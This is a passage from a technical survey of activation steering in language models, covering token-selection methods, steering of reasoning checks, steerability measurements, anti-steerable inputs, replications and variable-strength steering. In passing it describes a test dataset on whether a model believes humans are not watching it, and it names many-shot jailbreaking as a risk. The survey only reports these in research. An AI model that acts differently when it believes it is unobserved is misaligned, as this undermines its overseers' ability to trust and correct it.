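$$0 \le \phi - g\kappa_p < 1, \qquad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+\phi-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}$$

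The first part keeps the immediate correction from exceeding the alignment that carries over. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the second part only requires $g\kappa_i$ to stay below a limit that is at least 9, so this part is unlikely to matter. The proof does not cover the full, nonlinear behaviour of a language model.

The researchers steered the base models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reduce toxicity or to add fear or sadness, taking each direction from ten features of a sparse autoencoder. When they steered the fewest tokens, CLABS and a simpler rule that steers the least aligned tokens changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. On the emotion tasks, CLABS steered about half the tokens and achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them.

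The next table shows how steering against toxicity affected Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions. A win rate above 50% means a judge model picked the steered answer more often than the unsteered one. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Tokens steered | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
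| None | – | – | 23.0 |
| All | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Half, at random | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| Half, where the model is uncertain | 54.0% | 54.0% | 28.1 |
| Half, least aligned | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

Choosing the right tokens clearly helped, while the running average of past drift contributed less. In a separate toxicity test, CLABS reduced the toxicity score by 0.24 with the running average and 0.21 without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. On fear, even CLABS made answers less helpful, with win rates of 44.6% and 46.2% when it steered half the tokens, though steering every token did worse.

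These results do not show that later edits are better than an edit at the start. Eshraghi and colleagues compared their two rules with no steering, full steering, prompting, random choice, two rules based on uncertainty and one based on the autoencoder's error. None of these uses all its edits on the first tokens. A 10% budget allows about 13 edits in their 128-token continuations, so the missing comparison is steering only the first 13 tokens.

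The comparison also used the same strength for every token-selection rule. This isolates the effect of token choice, as intended, but steering can usually be stronger when it is applied to a few tokens than when it is repeated across many. The comparison may therefore understate both what steering a few tokens can achieve and what steering every token can achieve at a lower strength.

### Steering at paragraph breaks

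The argument for later edits is stronger in reasoning models, because some of their behaviours recur. A model solving a mathematics problem often writes "Wait" or "Let me verify" and rechecks an answer that was already right. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to shorten this reasoning by steering at paragraph breaks, where the next check may begin.

The direction comes from a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where a check was about to start, and edited each description so that it predicted an ordinary next step. The average change in the rebuilt activation became the steering direction $N$, with length one. At each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, the program applies

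$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, N$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

With steering, Qwen3 1.7B generated 45.8% fewer tokens on the full GSM8K test and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On the harder MATH-500, it generated 31.3% fewer and lost 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in all four model sizes tested, up to 235 billion parameters. A plain instruction to be concise reduced tokens on GSM8K by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy, so steering's practical advantage over prompting is limited.

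A separate test used single edits, each made from the description at its own paragraph break. Just before a paragraph that had begun with "Wait", the model started a doubting paragraph 96.5% of the time without steering and 74.2% of the time after one weak edit ($\alpha = 0.25$). With a random vector of the same length, the rate was 94.1%. One edit can change what the model does next, but Vitenko did not test whether it also prevents checks many paragraphs later.

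Starting to steer later made little difference. In a trial on 200 questions, steering from the first paragraph break saved 48.6% of tokens, and waiting until token 1,024 still saved 44.2%. This suggests that the method acts on each decision to check as it arises and does not depend on steering from the start.

Choosing which of those decisions to steer was harder. Vitenko trained a probe to predict when a check would correct a wrong answer. The probe did fairly well, ranking a paragraph break before a useful check above one without a useful check 84% of the time. The program then skipped steering wherever the probe predicted a useful check. This saved fewer tokens than skipping the same share of breaks at random (20.1% against 29.5%) and did not preserve more accuracy. CLABS had a simpler problem because it measured the same direction it was trying to change, while Vitenko's probe had to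 predict whether a check would be useful, which is a different property from whether the model is about to make one.

### How much do edited tokens affect later ones?

Vitenko's steering changes about 36 tokens in a typical answer, and each edited token stays in the key-value cache. To measure the effect of these cached edits, Vitenko ran the model over the text of 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) with and without the edits. The probability of the token right after an edited paragraph break changed by a typical factor of 793. Everywhere else, the edits could act only through the cache, and 99.1% of tokens had probabilities within 20% of their unedited values.

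In this setting, almost all the lasting effect must have come through the words the steered model had written. We therefore can't assume that any edited token will keep guiding an answer through attention. A last-token edit could still act through the cache, however. Vitenko edited the model at layer 20 of 28, so only the last few layers stored altered keys and values. Later tokens may also attend more to the end of a prompt than to a break between paragraphs. Zhu and Zhu searched layers from 10% to 90% of the model's depth and allowed edits up to ten times the length of an activation, so their edits could change the cache much more.

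Steering every token can make a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation. Kang, Liu and colleagues found this in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), as Vitenko reports. Each new token attends to the edited keys and values of earlier answers, and then receives its own edit. After three answers of 300 tokens each, steering every token leaves 900 edited tokens in the cache, while editing only the last prompt token of each turn leaves three.

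Vitenko found no such build-up. From the first paragraph to the fiftieth, steering removed 99–100% of detected doubt, and repetition did not increase, probably because paragraph breaks make up only 3–5% of the tokens. But Vitenko measured this within single answers, and the experiments by Zhu and Zhu and by Bao and colleagues also used separate questions rather than long conversations.

Belitsky and colleagues' cache steering, described earlier, also edits only once, so it cannot accumulate edits while the model writes an answer. It relies more on attention than a last-token intervention does, because it can influence even the first word only through the altered cache.

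## How well one vector works across prompts

Someone who builds a steering vector from a few hundred examples usually wants to use it on thousands of other inputs. The vector may fail on some inputs of the same kind as its examples, or stop working when the instructions around those inputs change. For example, a politeness vector built from customer complaints might make most replies more polite but a few ruder, and it might have much less effect once a developer adds a system prompt telling the model to be blunt.

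Tan and colleagues tested for both problems in 2024, adding their vectors at the last token of the prompt. Researchers still use their measures.

### The experiment

The study covers 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most come from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model generated to test the character and opinions of other models. The topics include religious and political views, personality traits such as narcissism, interest in music, and willingness to accept a new goal. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build a vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

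One dataset is about whether the model believes that humans aren't watching it. A typical question quotes a statement about working better in secret, asks whether the model would say it, and offers "(A) No" and "(B) Yes". The positive answer, the one that shows the behaviour, is B.

Tan and colleagues computed each vector as the difference in mean activations at the answer letter. They added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They chose these layers after testing every layer, and repeated the search on the datasets that responded worst to steering. The best layer was the same for almost all of these datasets, so a badly chosen layer probably doesn't explain the poor results.

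### Steerability and relative steerability

The score for each question is the logit difference introduced earlier, with $y_+$ as the positive answer and $y_-$ as the negative one:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

The researchers measured it at every strength $\lambda_i$ and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)^2}$$

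Here $\bar\lambda$ and $\bar m$ are the averages of the strengths and of the scores. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The score rises by 0.8 for each unit of strength, so the steerability is 0.8. If we consider only the two answer letters, the probability of the positive answer rises from 55% to 73% and then to 86%. The positive answer is more likely at all three strengths, so a positive slope doesn't mean that the vector changed any answers.

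A slope also doesn't show whether the scores lie on a straight line. Scores of 0.2, 3.0 and 1.8 give the same steerability, 0.8, even though the score fell from 3.0 to 1.8 when the strength rose from 0 to 1.

Relative steerability measures how well a vector works under a prompt other than the one it was built with. Let $v_A$ be a vector built from prompts of type $A$, and $v_B$ one built from prompts of type $B$. Both are tested on prompts of type $B$:

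$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

If the vector built for the new prompts has a slope of 0.8 and the borrowed one has a slope of 0.4, the relative steerability is 0.5. A value of 1 means the borrowed vector works just as well, and a negative value means the vectors push in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues first rescaled all the vectors for a dataset to the same length, because a longer vector would otherwise appear to steer better.

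Relative steerability is unreliable when its denominator, the slope of the vector built for the new prompts, is small. If that slope is only 0.05, a borrowed vector with a slope of 0.10 gets a relative steerability of 2, though neither vector has much effect. Tan and colleagues therefore excluded cases with a denominator below 0.25 when they looked for what predicts transfer.

### Inputs that respond in the wrong direction

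Earlier studies mostly reported averages, which can hide opposite effects. A vector with a slope of 2 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has an average steerability of 0.5, so it looks moderately effective.

Tan and colleagues calculated the slope for each input separately and found wide variation in every dataset, even with the prompt unchanged. In the dataset about accepting a neutral new goal, most slopes clustered around a high median, though the spread was large. In others, such as one about short-sighted planning, the slopes tended to form two separate groups. Sometimes one group had negative slopes, meaning that adding the vector made the behaviour less likely for those inputs.

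Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were of this kind. For those datasets, an engineer who adds the vector can't reliably predict which way the model's answer to a given question will move.

Some behaviours had a median steerability close to zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or poor in quality, or that the model may not represent such a behaviour as a single direction.

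### The answer letter matters

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues grouped the inputs by whether the positive answer was A or B and, for yes-or-no questions, by whether it was "Yes" or "No". Average steerability often differed greatly between groups, though it would have been the same in every group if the vector affected only the behaviour.

Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". Whether A or B was easier to steer towards varied by dataset. It was B in the dataset about a neutral new goal and A in one about self-awareness. The choice of word and letter explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

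These differences remained even though the researchers balanced the letters and words when they built the vectors. A balanced vector can still have a stronger effect when the wanted answer is A.

This bias also differs from a model's tendency to favour option A whatever the question, which adds the same amount to the score at every steering strength. Subtracting 0.5 to correct for that tendency changes scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 to −0.3, 0.5 and 1.3, but the slope is still 0.8. The usual correction therefore can't remove a difference in steerability.

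Tan and colleagues expect other biases of this kind. The letters were easy to check because the researchers had assigned them. A similar bias towards certain topics or phrasings would be much harder to notice.

### Changing the instructions

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that asked for the behaviour or its opposite. In the dataset about being watched, the sentence told the model either that it believed humans were not watching it or that it believed they were. It either replaced the system prompt, which otherwise asked for a helpful, honest and concise assistant, or came just before the question in the user's message. The researchers tested four changes:

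| Prompt used to build the vector | Prompt used to test it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | User message asks for the behaviour |
| Ordinary | User message asks for the opposite |
| System prompt asks for the behaviour | User message asks for the opposite |
| System prompt asks for the opposite | User message asks for the behaviour |

The next table gives the main results as rank correlations. A rank correlation of 1 means the cases are in the same order on both measures, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. "Change in unsteered behaviour" is the difference between the model's average scores under the two prompts without steering.

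| Measures compared | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability under ordinary and changed prompts | 0.891 | 0.694 |
| Variation between inputs under ordinary and changed prompts | 0.535 | 0.341 |
| Relative steerability and change in unsteered behaviour | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Similarity of the two prompts' vectors and change in unsteered behaviour | −0.63 | −0.86 |

The first row shows that behaviours that were easy to steer under the ordinary prompt mostly remained easy to steer under the changed ones, especially in Llama. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the effect, so it would still be 1 if changing the prompt halved every slope. Average steerability fell when the prompt changed, particularly in Qwen, and a few datasets did far better or worse than their ordinary results would suggest.

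The same datasets also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.769 under ordinary prompts and 0.586 under changed ones. Because the models differ in size, design and training data, Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They later tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, using only ordinary prompts, and found results close to those of the other models. How much steerability varied between inputs was less consistent across models, with correlations between Llama and Qwen of just under 0.5.

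Vectors transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This could be a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. But the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in ranks, and −0.46 for about 21%.

The change in unsteered behaviour was much more closely related to the direction of the vectors than to transfer. The more an instruction changed what the model did, the less the vector built with it resembled the one built without it. If a vector's direction determined how well it worked, the change in behaviour would have predicted transfer about as well. Apparently, then, two rather different vectors can steer the same inputs to a similar degree.

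### The limits of one scored letter

The test measures only the model's choice between two letters. Tan and colleagues give two reasons to think this choice matters. The two letters consistently had the highest logits, so the model was about to write one of them. Earlier work also found that when a written answer begins with a letter, the rest of the answer usually agrees with it.

A test that ends at the first token of the answer can't distinguish a last-token intervention from full steering. Tan and colleagues also did not try adding the vector to the rest of the prompt.

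The correlations of 0.891 and 0.694 may overstate how well a last-token intervention would work over several paragraphs. In the multiple-choice test, the vector has to outweigh the added instruction only once, but in a written answer each new token can attend to that unedited instruction again.

The prompt changes were also all of one type, a sentence about the behaviour itself. They show how the vector works when an instruction supports or opposes it, but not when the user changes the question's subject, language or layout.

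### Repeating the test with unchanged prompts

Independent checks are scarce partly because researchers tend to evaluate each new method on their own data. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, including Tan, criticised this habit in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024).

The closest replication is *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which used 36 datasets from the same collection and the same Llama 2 model and layer. Steering moved about a third of all inputs in the wrong direction, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. Braun and colleagues counted an input as anti-steerable if its score was lower at a strength of 1 than without steering, whereas Tan and colleagues used the slope over seven strengths. An input whose score has an upward slope over the seven strengths, but is lower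 at 1 than without steering, is therefore anti-steerable only by the replication's definition.

Braun and colleagues also kept the test prompts the same and varied the prompts used to build the vectors, trying seven combinations in all. Some of these prompts ended with the answer letter already filled in, as in the original study. Others stopped before the letter and used instructions or five worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour. For these, the researchers used the activation at the last prompt token.

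Every combination moved the average score in the right direction, and none was clearly better than the rest. Vectors built from the same questions under different prompts were sometimes almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. This supports the earlier indication that quite different directions can steer the same dataset about equally well. Reading activations at the last prompt token rather than at the answer letter also made no clear difference to the results.

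The replication also makes one of the original explanations less likely. Vectors built from different random samples varied widely when each sample had only 5 to 30 examples, but were nearly identical, with similarities above 0.99, when each had 200 to 500. Tan and colleagues had about 400 examples for each vector from the main collection, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have changed those vectors or made steering work on the datasets that didn't respond.

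Newer models have had only partial tests. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured steerability in six models, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. The Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 models had 3 and 8 billion. They found that the activations used to build a vector can largely predict its steerability (see the next section). But they calculated slopes from each dataset's average score, which doesn't show how many inputs were anti-steerable, and they did not change the instructions between building a vector and testing it.

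In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) tried to reduce failures by choosing a steering strength for each prompt. Their method samples several strengths from a range that depends on how similar the prompt is to the steering vector, then measures the effect of each. On ten datasets from the same collection, with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, it improved the score on just over 77% of prompts, so nearly a quarter still did not improve. This figure is not directly comparable with the original ones, because it measures the change in score at the chosen strength rather than a slope.

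*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports higher failure rates. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. On three of the four tasks, the ordinary difference in means pushed in the wrong direction at most layers. They also report reversal rates of 53–100%, but those are for one small component of the vector used alone, not the vector an engineer would normally add.

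Two details make this study hard to compare with the others. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from 20 pairs of examples, within the range where Braun and colleagues found vectors to be unstable. Azizi and colleagues also counted an input as reversed if the steered model gave the unwanted token a higher probability than the wanted one. They didn't subtract the unsteered result, so an input can count as reversed because the model already preferred the unwanted token without steering.

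### Later tests with changed prompts

Two studies from 2026 keep a vector fixed and change the prompt, though neither repeats the original experiment. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each method on ordinary prompts and kept it for all later tests. In those tests, they gave the model a different role, rewrote the template around the question, or encoded the text in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and symbols.

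The table shows the average probability of the target answer for difference-in-means vectors, in two of the eight behaviours they studied.

| Behaviour and prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, no steering | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Hallucination, steered | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| … with a new role | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
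| … with a new template | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| … in Base64 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, no steering | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Refusal, steered | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| … with a new role | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| … with a new template | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| … in Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Changing the role or template had mixed effects. A new role removed more than half of the gain on hallucination in the smaller Llama model, but it raised the refusal score in the larger one by 0.11. Base64 encoding brought every result close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options.

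Ding and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the steered model's score under the changed prompt by its score under the ordinary prompt, so these results don't show how much of each change was due to the vector. A new role might make the model refuse more often even without steering, and Base64 might prevent it from understanding the question. Tan and colleagues' slope avoids this problem because it is measured across different steering strengths under the same prompt.

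The ratio also favours vectors that achieved little to begin with. On refusal, difference in means on Gemma was the only one of eight combinations of model and method to pass the robustness test. The test uses the worst result, which was Base64 in every case. Gemma's score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so it kept 83%, while the smaller Llama model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.51, so it kept 66%.

The more encouraging evidence is from Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it, and checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. They tried to make it do so more often by adding steering vectors at every generated token.

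Whether steering worked depended on the model and the questions. In Gemma 3 12B, with the professor hint, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (a set of hard science questions). It had almost no effect in Gemma 3 4B, and in Qwen 3.5 9B it helped consistently only on GPQA.

Where steering worked, the vector's origin hardly mattered. On GPQA, a vector built with one type of hint did about as well on another type as a vector built for that type. Vectors also transferred between the three sets of questions. In Qwen, even vectors built on MMLU or BBH, where they had almost no effect, increased mentions of the hint on GPQA. The relative steerability of these vectors would be close to 1 if calculated from the effect at a single strength. The results also fit the conclusion that success depends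 more on the questions than on the vector.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues also counted answers that changed in the wrong direction. If $n_{\mathrm{gain}}$ of the $n$ answers began to mention the hint and $n_{\mathrm{loss}}$ stopped mentioning it, the overall effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\mathrm{gain}} - n_{\mathrm{loss}}}{n}$$

In several settings, steering produced many gains but almost as many losses. These losses resemble anti-steerable inputs, but almost any disturbance to a long piece of reasoning could make the model drop a remark it would otherwise have made.

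### Last-token and full steering when the prompt changes

No published study appears to have compared last-token and full steering using the same vectors across different instructions. The indirect evidence is mixed. Zhu and Zhu show that editing more tokens can make it harder to preserve an edit's effect when the input changes, which favours editing one. Bao and colleagues' experiments with prompts that oppose the vector favour full steering, but they trained separate vectors for prompt-only and full steering, and their prompt-only vectors edited four tokens.

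A direct test could use Tan and colleagues' datasets and changed prompts but let the models write out their answers. The researchers would build one vector for each behaviour and add it either at only the last prompt token or at that token and every generated token. Gao and colleagues found that the tolerable strength varies greatly with the choice of tokens, so the researchers would have to tune the strength separately for each choice, then keep it fixed when the prompt changed. They would also need the unsteered model's answers under every prompt to separate the vector's effect from the new instruction's. A written answer has no pair of letters to compare, so a judge would have to rate the behaviour, or the researchers could count gains and losses as Nguyen, Cox and colleagues did.

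## Why a vector works on some prompts and fails on others

A difference-in-means vector is an average over many prompts, and engineers usually add it at one strength. It can fail on a prompt because the average points the wrong way for that prompt, the model starts too far from the wanted answer, or the strength is wrong for some tokens.

### When the training examples disagree

Braun and colleagues measured how well the activation difference $\Delta_i$ from each training pair agrees with the steering vector $v$, the average of these differences, by their cosine similarity:

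$$\cos(\Delta_i, v) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here are two invented sets of three differences, each of length 5.

| Set | Differences | Average | Cosine similarities | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3), (4, −3), (5, 0) | (4.33, 0) | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.87 |
| B | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.8, −1 | 0.20 |

The sets differ only in the sign of one number. In set B, the vector points directly away from the third difference, so adding it would probably move the answer to that prompt in the wrong direction. The vector is also less than a quarter as long as in set A, because the differences partly cancel.

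Among the 36 datasets that Braun and colleagues tested, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. An engineer can calculate agreement from the training examples alone, before steering the model.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the lead author's master's thesis, measures how much the differences cancel by dividing their average length by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is 1.15 for set A and 5 for set B. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by their mean cosine similarity to the vector, so these values correspond to similarities of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference is therefore about 60 degrees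 from the vector.

The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in datasets that were easy to steer and those that were hard to steer, so the thesis attributes most of the unreliability to the directions of the differences. In the six most steerable datasets, vectors raised the logit difference by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the type of training prompt, and moved 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs the wrong way. In the six least steerable, they moved about half the inputs the wrong way, and the average effect was negative for some types of training prompt.

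A second predictor is how well the vector separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two group means and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along the line. Suppose the means are at 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both are 2, $d'$ is 1, and about 31% of the positive examples fall on the negative side (assuming a normal distribution). A higher $d'$ also went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Where the groups overlap, an activation's position on the line is a poor guide to the model's answer, so moving the activation along the line is less likely to change that answer as intended.

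In the hard datasets, the thesis found other directions along which the groups overlapped little or not at all. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours linearly in a direction that the difference in means misses, because the thesis measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations that it used to find the directions. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with so many entries a classifier can separate almost any two groups of 500, even random ones.

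### How far the disagreement explains the failures

The evidence on agreement is correlational, as the thesis acknowledges. In its comparison of training prompts, adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree more, but the resulting vectors steered no better than the others. This was true even with instructions and no answer letter filled in, where ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full dataset.

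A likely reason is that every positive prompt in a dataset contained the same instruction. Each difference then includes the effect of that instruction, which makes the differences more alike but not necessarily more relevant to the answer. Agreement between the differences may therefore help in comparing behaviours when the training prompts have the same form, but not in choosing between forms of training prompt.

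Vector length may also account for part of the link between agreement and effect size. Braun and colleagues used a strength of 1 in most of their experiments. If they kept the vectors at their original lengths, as their formulas imply, datasets with more cancellation had shorter vectors and so got a smaller push. That would explain a small average effect, but not by itself why so many inputs moved the wrong way.

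The thesis also compared vectors built from different training prompts. These vectors tended to do well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types, but the correlations across individual inputs were much more mixed, and some were negative. An input that is anti-steerable with one vector may therefore respond correctly to another.

All of this evidence comes from one model, Llama 2, answering multiple-choice questions. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that training activations also largely predict steerability in six newer models, which suggests that the general pattern is not limited to Llama 2.

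### When prompts start from different places

A vector could push every prompt in the right direction by the same amount and still change only some of the answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this in terms of Bayesian belief. They treat a language model as having some degree of belief in a concept $c$, such as a narcissistic persona, as opposed to its absence, $c'$. Steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence, and worked examples in the prompt then add evidence. With the symbols changed to match the rest of this reference, their formula for a prompt $x$ is

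$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + k\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the log odds of the concept. On the right, $b$ is the starting value, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $k$ is the effect of one unit of strength. $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $\gamma$ sets how much they count, and $\delta$ makes each additional example count less than the one before.

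Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log odds on three prompts with different starting values.

| Log odds before steering | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% |
| −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

The vector changes the most likely answer only for the second prompt, because the first starts too far from the threshold and the third has already passed it.

The formula also gives the number of examples at which the concept becomes more likely than not:

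$$N^* = \left[-\frac{b + k\alpha}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

With invented values of $b = -4$, $k = \gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples. Steering at a strength of 2 reduces this to 4, and steering at −2 raises it to 36. Near the threshold, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can switch the behaviour abruptly. This matters for safety because in many-shot jailbreaking, attackers fill a prompt with dozens of examples of the bad behaviour they want.

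Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five sets of yes/no questions. The questions in each set asked whether the model would make statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Each question came after up to 128 examples answered in character. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for thresholds.

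The formula fits average behaviour impressively, but it uses a single $k$ for all the prompts in a dataset. If "yes" and "no" take up nearly all the probability, the log odds are the same as the logit difference that Tan and colleagues measured, and $k$ is the steerability. The formula therefore implies the same steerability for every prompt, whereas they found wide variation and many negative values. It can explain why the same push changes the probability of an answer by different amounts on different prompts, but not why it shifts the answer in the wrong direction on some of them.

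It also doesn't fully explain what happens when the instructions change. If it did, an instruction that opposes the behaviour would lower the starting log odds without changing the slope, but Tan and colleagues found that the average slope fell too.

The formula also held only over a moderate range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues studied only concepts with two values and one method of building vectors.

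### When tokens need different strengths

Heyman and Vandeputte, who developed PSR to imitate prompting, looked for the problem within a single answer. A steering prompt for sycophancy changed the activations most at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. If a vector is added equally at every token, a strength that suits those tokens may be too high for the rest.

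PSR calculates each token's strength from its own activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

Training sets the direction $v$, as well as $w$ and $b$, which determine the strength. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 at a full stop and −1 in the middle of a phrase, the method adds $2\alpha v$ at the full stop and nothing mid-phrase. The edit is rank-1, meaning that its size can vary but it always lies along $v$.

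Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on formatting instructions, such as writing an answer in a given number of sections. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction. They trained all the steering methods here to make correctly formatted answers more probable and did not tune the overall strength $\alpha$ afterwards.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
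|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Fixed strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Variable strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Fixed strength, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Variable strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

At one layer, a fixed strength achieved almost nothing in three of the four models, while a variable strength worked more than half the time in all four. This is good evidence that steering can fail because its strength is fixed.

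Steering every layer reduced the advantage, and in Mistral a fixed strength did better. In tests on personality traits, the two methods were nearly equal when applied at all layers. Heyman and Vandeputte found a possible reason. When they steered every token equally at one layer, the pattern across tokens in later layers began to resemble the one that prompting produces. Later layers can apparently correct some of the difference between steering and prompting.

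The method also failed to reproduce the effect of some instructions. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the one-layer version to match the activations that prompting produces, rather than to produce the right answers, the steered models followed only 22% to 48% of the formatting instructions. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the mismatch, which suggests that the prompt's effect doesn't lie along a single direction. Five types also included a detail that changes from prompt to prompt, such as the number of sections to write, which a single vector can't specify. Without those five types, the version that steers all layers did better than prompting in three of the four models.

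### Letting the activation set the strength

Other methods keep an existing steering vector and learn only how much of it to add. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use the rule

$$h' = h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\,v$$

They first find $v$ at each layer in one of the usual ways. They then train the "sensing vector" $c$ and the constant $c_0$ on ten prompts with example answers, to make the steered model more likely to write those answers. If $c$ is zero, the rule is ordinary steering at strength $c_0$.

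On 11 tasks, the variable strength raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 86.5% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 74.4% to 88.0% in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 73.8% to 83.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions in these tests came from the recursive feature machine, which Davarmanesh and colleagues also used. With difference-in-means vectors, the gains ranged from 1.6 to 13.2 points across the four models tested.

The gains depended strongly on the task. The table gives average accuracy over the four models, in per cent.

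| Task | Fixed strength | Variable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Translation into Chinese and French | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

A fixed steering strength suits sentiment and vocabulary because they can affect nearly every sentence in the same way. It suits arithmetic and translation less well because they require different things at different points in the answer. Much steering research tests sentiment, style and refusal, which may have made a fixed strength look more adequate than it is.

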